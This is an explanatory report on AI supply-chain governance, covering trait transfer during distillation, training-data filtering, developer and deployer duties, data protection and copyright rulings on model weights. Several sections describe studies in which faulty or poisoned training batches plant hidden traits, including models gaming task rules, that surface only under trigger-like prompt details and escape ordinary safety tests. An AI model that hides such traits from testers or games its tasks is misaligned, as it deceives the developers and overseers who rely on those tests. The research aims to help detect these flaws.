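When a company uses a large commercial model to teach a small open-weight one, the two are normally built on different base models. Hidden traits are then a smaller worry than flaws visible in the outputs, such as lower scores for older applicants, which a student can copy whatever its base. The risk of hidden transfer is greater when a developer uses one version of its own model to generate training data for another. Tang and colleagues also found more consistent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of its finished text, a method developers increasingly use in post-training.

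### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues think the danger is overstated. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect appeared only for some sizes of add-on and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student model trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when that instruction was present. Without any instruction, it never did so in more than 13.1%, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

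But their title overstates the finding. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while retraining all the weights of a small model, so it can't be purely an artefact of LoRA. Even a fault that occurred only with LoRA would affect many companies, because LoRA is popular.

A trait that depends on the prompt may not show up in most uses of a model, but a tester who leaves out the opening instruction may miss it.

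### Why checking each dataset separately isn't enough

Training data on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others, which makes it hard for a developer to screen the batches it buys, generates and collects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) builds on the discovery that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A screen for hateful or violent text would not catch the insecure code.

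In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that a batch of data can have almost no effect when a model trains on it alone, yet change the model's behaviour once harmless data of the same kind is added. In one experiment, the faulty batch consisted of number lists from a teacher model instructed to answer in German. A student model trained only on these lists never used German. When the team added ordinary lists to the training data, the student answered in German up to 72% of the time, but only when a prompt shared an incidental detail with the faulty batch.

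Clarke and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. In the faulty batch, the trait always appears with both the task and the incidental detail, so that batch alone can't show which of the two the trait belongs to. The harmless data contain the same task without the trait, which leaves only the detail to explain it. Completely unrelated harmless data usually had a much weaker effect or none.

The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait, gaming the rules of a task instead of doing it properly. A student trained only on examples of this gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Adding clean examples raised the rate to 15.7% under the special instruction that had accompanied the faulty examples, but barely changed it under a normal instruction. A safety test of the faulty batch alone, or of the finished model with ordinary prompts,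 would have found almost nothing.

The language-model experiments used two small models and data designed for the purpose, so it isn't known how often this happens by accident. Clarke and colleagues think it could happen when a developer distils several specialised models into one. If a single teacher has a fault, the student might show it only in that teacher's subject. They suggest removing details that identify the source of each batch, such as distinctive templates, before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this. For now, the recruitment company's best check on its finished tool is to include test prompts that use the same instructions and document layouts as its training data, because this kind of fault might appear only on those prompts.

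## The argument for placing duties on upstream suppliers

The recruitment company can test its finished tool, but it can't inspect the data behind its supplier's model or retrain that model. The case for putting duties on developers starts from this difference:

1. Some flaws in training data and models spread to many applications.
2. Deployers often can't see or repair those flaws.
3. Developers can prevent them at a lower total cost.
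4. The market won't make developers do so.
5. Therefore, developers should have a duty to act before they release a model.

The conclusion also depends on a moral principle, roughly that whoever can prevent a serious harm at the least cost should have to do so when nothing else will make them. The economic analysis of accident law uses a similar principle. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it places liability on the party best placed to reduce expected harm at the least cost. The objections below concern the facts more than the principle.

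### Flaws that a customer can override

A deployer's own data may matter more than the base model. Fine-tuning data can create or correct a bias, so a developer could spend heavily on making its model fairer with little effect on finished products.

*AI Supply Chains* (2025) contains a mathematical version of this objection. It treats a base model as a weighted sum of features, *f*(**x**) = Σ *wᵢφᵢ*(**x**), and assumes that fine-tuning keeps the features *φᵢ* but replaces the weights *wᵢ* with new ones, *rᵢ*. Suppose the developer trained the model so that its scores barely depend on gender, and a customer wants scores that barely depend on age. Then

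(ε_new / ε_old) × *A* ≤ ‖**r**‖ ≤ η × *B*.

Here ε_old and ε_new measure how strongly the scores depend on gender before and after fine-tuning, η measures how strongly the new scores depend on age, and ‖**r**‖ is the overall size of the new weights. The customer can undo the developer's work on gender, which makes ε_new / ε_old large. If *A* and *B* stay about the same, doing so requires larger weights, which increase η and so make the scores depend more on age. Because *A* and *B* vary with the models, the result shows the direction of this effect but not its size. It still shows that an upstream fix may fail to reach the application and may also hinder a customer with different aims.

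This is a good objection to a general duty to make base models fair, but the argument for upstream duties requires only that some flaws reach later applications. Fine-tuning on old CVs won't reliably remove a memorised phone number, and prompting doesn't remove a model's stereotypes. If many employers use the same model, they may also turn down the same people. The case for a duty is therefore strongest for flaws like these and weaker for biases that depend mostly on the deployer's own data.

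### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can't see along its supply chain. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn, but little beyond that. Assessing a risk requires knowing both how the model was made, which the developer knows, and how people will use it, which the deployer knows. In many cases, therefore, nobody knows enough to assess the risk reliably.

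For example, the developer, the recruitment company and an employer could each add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation can see only the prompts it wrote, although the combination determines what the model does. If the tool starts to favour talkative candidates, the recruitment company may not find the cause in its own prompt.

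*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses AI may not know about risks from further up the supply chain. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way two suppliers' components interact, so that it appears only when someone uses the finished system. Disclosure rules would help with the first problem but do little about the other two.

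Explanations can lose accuracy as they pass down the supply chain, even when every company is honest. An employer may have to tell an applicant why its hiring tool rejected her when the tool relies on several companies' models. *AI Supply Chains* considers a case where each company supplies an approximate explanation of its own model and the employer combines them. The squared error can grow by a constant factor at every step. If that factor were 2, the squared error at the top of a chain of five models could be 16 times as large at the bottom, not counting errors added along the way. In simulations with small artificial networks, longer chains produced less accurate explanations, and an applicant following them would have had to change more about herself to get a different result.

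Deployers can protect themselves in several ways, but each has limits. The recruitment company can test the tool with invented CVs, though tests can miss a memorised phone number. It can demand promises from its supplier, but Cobbe and colleagues describe providers as typically offering "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts to customers who may be small and have no AI expertise. Switching to another supplier can be expensive because, as Hopkins and colleagues note, companies build their applications around the peculiarities of one model.

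The horizon also limits what developers can see, which is a harder problem for the argument. Nobody can fairly blame a developer for failing to foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Cobbe and colleagues suggest checks on new customers and monitoring for misuse, but admit that these extend a provider's view by only one or two steps.

Some flaws are bad whatever the use, so a duty to fix them doesn't depend on foreseeing later applications. A developer can remove passport scans and abuse images from its training data without knowing that its model will rank accountants. Where the harm depends on the use, suppliers' limited foresight supports a duty to tell customers about known weaknesses, but not a duty to prevent every bad result.

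Putting the duty on the wrong company can also do harm. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the proposed EU AI Act because it could have made a customer who used a model for an unintended purpose responsible for how another company had trained it. They feared that such customers would pretend to comply, while the company that trained the model faced no obligation.

### Whether prevention is cheaper upstream

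A rough formula shows what the claim about cost involves. If a developer and its customers could prevent a flaw equally well, acting upstream would be cheaper when

*F* + *S* < *n* × *d*,

where *F* is the developer's cost, *S* is the cost of any side effects, *n* is the number of deployers that would otherwise have to deal with the flaw, and *d* is the cost to each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer would pay $2 million and each deployer $10,000. With no side effects, upstream prevention is cheaper if the flaw matters to more than 200 deployers. If it also makes the model worse in ways that cost users $1 million, the threshold rises to 300.

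Some flaws are clearly cheaper to fix upstream. A supplier can remove a duplicated web page from the training data once, whereas thousands of companies would each have to search for the phone number on it, and most couldn't remove it anyway. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that studies of social welfare tend to find developers to be the "least-cost avoiders", meaning the parties who can prevent harm most cheaply. Operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, or as developers know more than operators do. The paper is about catastrophes, so its conclusion may not apply to a CV-screening tool that a recruiter supervises.

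Harms that depend on context are the clearest exception. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, compare a chatbot for medical screening with one for checking grammar. Stereotypes could be a problem in both, but medical malpractice is a concern only in the first. A developer that made every customer's model as cautious as a hospital needs would burden thousands of companies to protect a few. In the formula, *n* would be small and *S* large, so the hospital's supplier should make the model more cautious instead.

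### What filters throw away

Cleaning data can have side effects that harm the people it is supposed to protect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. C4's creators had discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

The researchers used software to sort pages by the variety of English they most resembled, then compared the collection with and without the filter.

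| Variety of English | Pages the filter removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Only about 31% of a sample of 100,000 discarded pages belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be discarded. The researchers read some of the discarded pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

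However, the blocklist filter wasn't the main reason C4 has so little African American English. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the final collection, and working backwards from the removal rates gives only about 0.11% before filtering. The software that identified the dialect was also trained on tweets, so it may have misjudged ordinary web pages. Even so, removing 42% of such a small amount is a serious loss, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists.

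Newer filters have different side effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven of them to web pages from August 2024 and counted how many sentences naming well-known people each filter removed. They sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or postcolonial. The postcolonial group includes minorities such as African Americans. The table shows four of the filters.

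| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The side effects of filtering depend heavily on the filter, so a developer has to measure them. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of the word list and the classifier. But the two quality filters removed far more text and affected men more.

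Outsiders usually can't measure the damage from filtering on the developer's behalf. Dodge's team could do so for C4 only because both the filtered and unfiltered versions were available. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention filtering out harmful text.

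Filtering can still be useful, and it worked well for keeping knowledge of dangerous biology out of models. But a law requiring developers to remove all "harmful" text would encourage crude filters. A safer law would require them to reduce particular harms and report what their filters remove.

### When toxic data makes a model easier to correct

A more surprising objection is that removing bad data can make bad behaviour harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with small language models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the training data.

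Their explanation is that a network represents concepts as directions in its internal activity. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. The researchers measured the entanglement of concept *i* as

*Eᵢ* = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|, taken over every other concept *j*,

where each **v** is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept shares nothing with any other, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. A model that has seen more toxic text may similarly represent toxicity more distinctly, so that a developer can suppress it without damaging much else.

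The team then tried several corrections, including steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it writes. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean training data | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
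| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every correction. Under strong steering, it also resisted attacks slightly better. Prompts designed to get harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model. However, strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on toxic data. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan's share of the training data rose above 10%.

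These models had only about a billion parameters, so this evidence doesn't justify training a large model on data that is 10% 4chan. If the weights are released, anyone who downloads them can leave out the correction and get a model that is worse than one trained on clean data.

For insults and slurs, the study is a good reason to judge developers by how their finished models behave rather than by how clean their data look. This doesn't apply to abuse images and private documents, because the objection to holding them doesn't depend on what the model produces.

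### Small firms, open models and control

When eSafety drafted binding rules on abuse material and other seriously harmful content, the Communications Alliance, the main industry body for Australian communications companies, supported the aim but raised several practical objections (Communications Alliance, 2024). It complained that the rules treated a company as the provider of a service merely because it made the service available. Such a company may be reselling technology it can't alter. The Alliance gave the example of a business that offers Microsoft's Copilot to its customers, and argued that control lies with "the real provider of the AI".

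The submission made a similar point about platforms that host models for download. A platform can choose which models to list, but it has no contact with people after they download one, so it can't scan their prompts or answer complaints from users of the products they build. The submission also warned that Australia was fixing definitions before international standards had settled. It said the rules were too complicated for small services without lawyers, and that even industry experts who had worked on earlier codes struggled to understand them.

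The objection about downloads is convincing against duties that apply after release, but much less so against those that apply before it. A developer of open-weight models can clean its data and test the model, and the Alliance itself accepts that a platform can decide what to list. Since nobody can recall downloaded copies, suppliers have a reason to do more before release.

The Alliance proposed focusing on whoever controls the content or deploys it to the end user. This works when one company does both. When a reseller deploys a model it can't change, the proposal covers two different companies, and the Alliance's own complaint about resellers suggests that the company with control should have the duty.

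*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses possible duties for upstream developers, such as leaving a safety margin for later changes to a model and telling customers which changes are likely to increase the risk. But developers can't predict or analyse every change, and many of the duties would be impractical for open models. A developer that feared punishment for its customers' mistakes might forbid them to modify its model, which would hold back useful work and give large suppliers even more power.

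Duties on upstream suppliers pose a serious risk to small developers. Legal and audit costs don't fall in proportion to a developer's size, so a rule that Google could easily afford to follow could stop a university from releasing a model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* notes the reply that the industry tends towards natural monopoly anyway, but that offers little reassurance because dependence on a few models is part of the problem. Universities and nonprofits are also among the few developers that publish their training data, and without them researchers would find it harder to check anyone's filters.

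A sensible duty would therefore vary with the risk and the likely number of users. Some parts would still have to apply to every supplier. An image model trained on abuse material is unacceptable even if the model and its developer are small. Shared tools could lower the cost of compliance, and the experiment on filtering dangerous biology material showed that filtering needn't be expensive.

### Why buyers may not solve the problem

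Laufer and colleagues use game theory to show why developers may supply too little safety without rules, even when buyers want safe products, and why a badly placed rule can make things worse.

Their simplest game has one developer and one deployer. The developer brings a model to safety level *s*₀. The deployer then adapts it and brings the finished product to *s*₁, which can't be lower than *s*₀. Revenue is *r* for each unit of safety in the finished product, and the developer gets a share δ of it. Each company pays for the safety that it adds:

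developer's profit = δ*rs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

deployer's profit = (1 − δ)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Because cost rises with the square of the improvement, each further improvement costs more than the last. If revenue is 2 per unit of safety, each company receives a fixed half, and both cost coefficients, *c*₀ and *c*₁, are 1, then the developer's profit is *s*₁ − *s*₀² and the deployer's is *s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)².

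Solving the game starts with the last move, which is the deployer's. Each extra unit of safety earns the deployer 1. If it has already added an amount *x*, adding a little more costs it 2*x* per unit, so it stops at *x* = 0.5. The developer can predict this and has the same benefit and cost per unit, so it also adds 0.5. The product's total safety is 1.0, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.9, which is less than the 1.0 the product had already reached. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.9 even if it gets no help. If the developer supplies nothing, it earns 0.9 at no cost, which is better than 0.75. The deployer then has to add all 0.9 itself at a cost of 0.81. It still makes a profit of 0.09, so it stays in business and complies. The rule has reduced the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.9.

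If the regulator also requires the developer to supply at least 0.6, the developer supplies exactly that. The deployer again finds it worthwhile to add 0.5, which brings the product to 1.1. The table includes two more rules, worked out in the same way.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for finished product | Developer supplies | Product reaches | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
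| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the third row, only the developer's minimum affects the result. The product would reach 1.1 even if the regulator abolished the deployer's minimum, because the deployer goes beyond 0.9 by choice. The last row supports regulating both companies, because the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without rules.

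The developer and the deployer could have agreed to do this without a regulator, but neither could have trusted the other to keep the agreement. Once the developer has done its part, the deployer makes more money by adding only 0.5. The law makes each company's promise believable, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. A contract could do the same if each company could check the other's work, but the accountability horizon makes that difficult.

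A strict rule for the deployer alone also makes the product safer, as the fourth row shows. The product's safety reaches 1.2, but the deployer does nearly all the work and makes no profit. The two companies together spend about 1.21 on safety, compared with 0.72 when they share the work more evenly. With these numbers, a rule for the deployer alone reduces safety only if it sets the minimum between 0.75 and 1.0, and a lower minimum has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share.

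### How far to trust the game

The most important assumption is that buyers reward safety. Without rules, the companies in the example still provide some safety, but less than would be most profitable for them together. A single company that did both jobs would choose a safety level of 2.0. Each of the separate companies stops early because it pays the full cost of its own improvements but gets only half the revenue.

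In hiring, the employer buys the tool, but the applicant needs the protection. An employer may pay more for a tool that lowers its legal risk, but it has less reason to care whether applicants are also losing out at twenty other firms. If buyers paid nothing for safety, neither the upstream supplier nor the deployer would provide any without a rule. A rule for the deployer alone can therefore reduce safety only if the market already provides some, and in that case the general argument for regulation is weaker.

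Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but in the game a deployer can't make a model less safe, so a minimum standard for the developer might achieve less than 1.1 in practice. The regulator in the game must also be able to measure safety as a single number and punish any shortfall, which is optimistic because a model can become fairer and leak more personal data at the same time. Laufer and colleagues also analyse a version in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and weak rules can backfire there too.

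Real developers don't simply take a fixed share of their customers' revenue either. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that a developer can earn money both when a customer fine-tunes its model and when the customer uses the result. A developer that charges for fine-tuning might even profit when customers have to correct its mistakes. The game shows how a reasonable-looking rule can fail, but a regulator can't use it to decide where to set the minimum.

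### Dividing the duty

The argument for duties on developers also leaves room for duties on deployers. If deployers had none, the recruitment company could train its tool on biased hiring records and blame the supplier. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* adds that a regulator with powers only over upstream companies might be unable to stop a customer from making a model dangerous. A large developer could exploit the same gap by setting up a subsidiary to do its fine-tuning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the cost will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

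Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible in regulated fields such as finance, but would also hold suppliers responsible according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is vaguer than making one company responsible for everything, but it fits the evidence better. In the case of the recruitment company's tool, the developer would be responsible for abuse images or passport scans in the training data, and the recruitment company for its hiring records and cut-off scores. They would share responsibility for stereotypes that the developer could have reduced and the recruitment company could have found by testing.

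According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a Colorado law passed that year divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases. A court can do this only if someone can work out which company caused the problem. If the developer kept no record of its data and tests, a rejected applicant may be unable to prove that the developer was at fault. A duty to act before release should therefore include a duty to keep those records.

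## Whether unlawful training makes later use of a model unlawful

Suppose a court finds that the supplier of the recruitment company's base model broke the law when it trained the model. The recruitment company collected none of the data, but it has built its product on the result. Whether it can carry on depends on three questions:

1. Was it lawful to collect the data and train on them?
2. Do the model's weights contain personal data or copies of protected works?
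3. Does a fault at either stage affect a deployer that had no part in it?

Whether training was lawful doesn't by itself determine whether later use of the model is lawful. A developer might train on pirated novels and produce a model that memorises none of them, or copy songs lawfully for analysis and produce a model that can reproduce them. In copyright, Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly distinguishes whether training is lawful from whether the finished model is itself an illegal copy.

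### When a model counts as anonymous

The main official guidance on personal data is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. The Irish authority had asked for a common position. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous.

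The EDPB accepts this claim only if it is very unlikely that somebody could obtain personal data about people in the training data, either by extracting it from the model or by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. An authority has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and it should ask the developer for evidence. A model designed to provide personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can never meet this test.

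The EDPB describes an acceptable likelihood as "insignificant" but gives no number, so it is hard to predict how an authority would judge the model that completed about 1% of email addresses in the tests by Luo and colleagues. The EDPB also recognises that a model can yield inaccurate personal data through statistical inference. A wrong guess about Priya Nair might then count against treating the model as anonymous if her details were in its training data.

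### What a breach in training means for later use

The EDPB describes three situations in which a developer has processed personal data unlawfully to train a model.

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The weights retain personal data, and the developer itself uses the model | The authority decides case by case; an order to delete the data would also prevent the developer from using them later |
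| The weights retain personal data, and a different organisation deploys the model | The authority considers whether the deployer properly checked how the developer had trained the model |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect its use |

The recruitment company would usually be in the second situation. The EDPB expects such a deployer to check where the training data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found that the developer broke the law. After a public finding, the deployer can't plausibly say it didn't know. The check should be more thorough when using the model poses greater risks to the people whose data went into it.

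A developer's declaration that its product complies with data protection law may help, but the EDPB doesn't treat it as conclusive. Safeguards also matter if the deployer relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground for processing personal data without consent when the organisation's reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. For example, a filter that the deployer can't remove makes disclosure of personal data less likely. The balance also depends on how serious the developer's breach was.

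If the developer has made the model anonymous, an authority can still punish the original breach. The GDPR applies again as soon as the deployer feeds in new personal data, which the recruitment company does with every CV. National law can be stricter than the EDPB's general approach. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that forbids using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

### Hamburg's view that a language model stores no personal data

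The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), published before the EDPB's Opinion, reaches a different conclusion. Its argument starts from how a model processes text. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how likely each token is to follow others. According to the paper, none of these fragments identifies anyone, and the full name appears nowhere in the model. Hamburg contrasts them with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person or object.

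This part of the argument is weak, because a computer also stores an ordinary document as numbers that mean little separately. What matters is whether somebody can get the information back. Hamburg is right that nobody can reconstruct an entire training dataset from a model, but Cooper and colleagues recovered almost a whole novel from one, which is far longer than a person's address.

Hamburg's argument about effort is better. Under the Court's case law, information is personal only if somebody could identify the person lawfully and without disproportionate effort. Extracting training data usually takes expertise and a lot of time, and checking whether the result is real may require the original data. Deliberately getting around a developer's safeguards may also be illegal in Germany. The low success rates that Luo and colleagues found support this argument. However, Borkar and colleagues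 showed that further training can make previously hidden addresses extractable, so the results of testing a base model may no longer apply after a customer fine-tunes it.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues, contrary to Hamburg, that models can themselves be personal data because they memorise it. It notes that larger models memorise more, which would make Hamburg's position harder to defend as models grow.

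The difference matters most to deployers. Hamburg holds the developer solely responsible for a breach during training and sees no data protection issue in keeping a language model on a company's server. The deployer must still handle inputs and outputs lawfully, for example by correcting false information about someone, and should use filters to prevent extraction. It also needs a legal basis for any personal data it uses in fine-tuning. The EDPB's view is that a deployer must also investigate the training unless the model is anonymous. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that this would take considerable effort. A small company would probably have to rely on what its supplier and the authorities have published.

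The Opinion didn't settle the matter. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, invited comments until 31 August 2025 through its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes aren't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone, but personal for the organisation that holds the key to the codes. A small deployer could use the ruling to argue that a model's weights could be personal data for the developer but not for its customers, although the case wasn't about AI.

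In November 2025 the European Commission proposed putting a similar rule into the GDPR. It also proposed stating expressly that organisations may rely on legitimate interest when they develop AI models. This second change would make it easier to show that training was lawful, but wouldn't settle whether the weights contain personal data.

### The Munich court finds songs in the weights

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining. As Kochetkov (2026) explains in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, it lets people copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. The exception may make training lawful without making it lawful for the finished model to contain copies of those works.

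GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court found that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court ruled that this memorisation was itself a form of copying. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the models gave the tokens of the memorised lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100%.

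OpenAI relied on the mining exception. The court accepted that the exception could cover copies made while preparing training data, but not copies that remained in the model, because keeping them served no analytical purpose. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, adds that the court treated the lyrics in the chatbot's answers as a further act of copying.

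The same chamber of the court extended this reasoning to music in *GEMA v Suno* on 31 July 2026. Suno had trained its music generator in the United States on millions of recordings taken from YouTube. When GEMA entered only the lyrics, title and style of six famous songs, including "Daddy Cool", the generator produced recognisable versions of their melodies. According to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that lyrics affect where a melody's stresses fall but don't determine the melody itself, so the melodies must have come from the model.

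GEMA had repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results, but the court replied that repeating a prompt doesn't change the model's probabilities. The court's reply is convincing on the question of memorisation, because 176 attempts are far too few to produce a famous melody by luck. Suno also argued that its weights were too small to hold even 1% of its training data, but GEMA claimed only that the weights held six songs. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which leaves out detail but still contains the music.

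The court went further on the mining exception, saying that it doesn't cover training on protected works at all if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology. Since large models generally memorise at least some of their data, this could make the exception almost useless to developers of generative AI. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, had already criticised the OpenAI ruling for stretching the meaning of copying and undermining the exception. That criticism seems strongest where a model has memorised a work only faintly, and less persuasive where a simple request makes the model reproduce a famous song.

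Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's case was still under appeal on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), and Suno can appeal too.

### Why the English court disagreed

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court rejected the main copyright claim in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" by making Stable Diffusion's weights available there.

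Under English law, an article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty therefore argued that it didn't need to prove that the weights contained its photographs. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could be an "article". But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that these weights had never stored or reproduced Getty's works.

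| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty Images v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Particular song lyrics | Photographs used in training |
| Claimant's argument about the weights | They contain the lyrics | They are an infringing copy even if they contain no photographs |
| Court's finding | The weights contain copies | The weights don't contain copies |

The two courts differ on what counts as a copy, since the Munich judges accepted probabilities spread across billions of weights as one. They also had different evidence. GEMA showed that the models could reproduce particular lyrics, while Getty's argument didn't depend on proving that the model had memorised any particular photograph. An English claimant with proof of memorisation might do better. The technical evidence also supports assessing each work separately, because the same model can memorise nearly all of one book and almost none of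 another.

Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal won't answer every question about AI and copyright in the UK (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). In particular, a court can't decide whether training in the UK would be lawful in a case where nobody has shown that any took place there.

A ruling from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) could make national courts' rulings consistent, but its first case on generative AI may not. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains about Google's use of its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended on 3 November 2026 that it refuse to answer the questions about training. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained its models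 on the articles, and training isn't an "online use" of a press publication.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, still discusses training and treats it as involving acts of copying, but he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. dasTECHNO reports in *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) that he would allow most training, though his advice doesn't bind the Court.

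### What Bartz decided about training and piracy

The United States has no copyright exception specifically for AI training, so courts apply the fair use doctrine, which weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. In *Bartz v Anthropic* (2025), a federal court in California ruled that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated books and keeping them in a central library was not.

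In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about pirated books. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded, but it didn't have to delete any models. The company was at fault for how it acquired and kept the books, and neither the ruling nor the settlement made it unlawful for customers to use the models.

*Bartz* doesn't protect every kind of training, however. The authors hadn't claimed that Anthropic's models gave users infringing copies of their books, and the judge indicated that such a claim would have made it a different case. The Munich court relied on this difference when it applied US law to Suno's training and rejected fair use. Kochetkov also cites *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence* (2025), where another federal court rejected the defence because Ross's use was commercial and didn't transform the original material. That court also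 recognised a market for licensing training data.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can order a company to delete a model as well as the data used to train it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about its use of facial recognition and had kept their photographs after they closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photographs and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. If it had deleted only the photographs, it could have kept most of the commercial benefit of using them.

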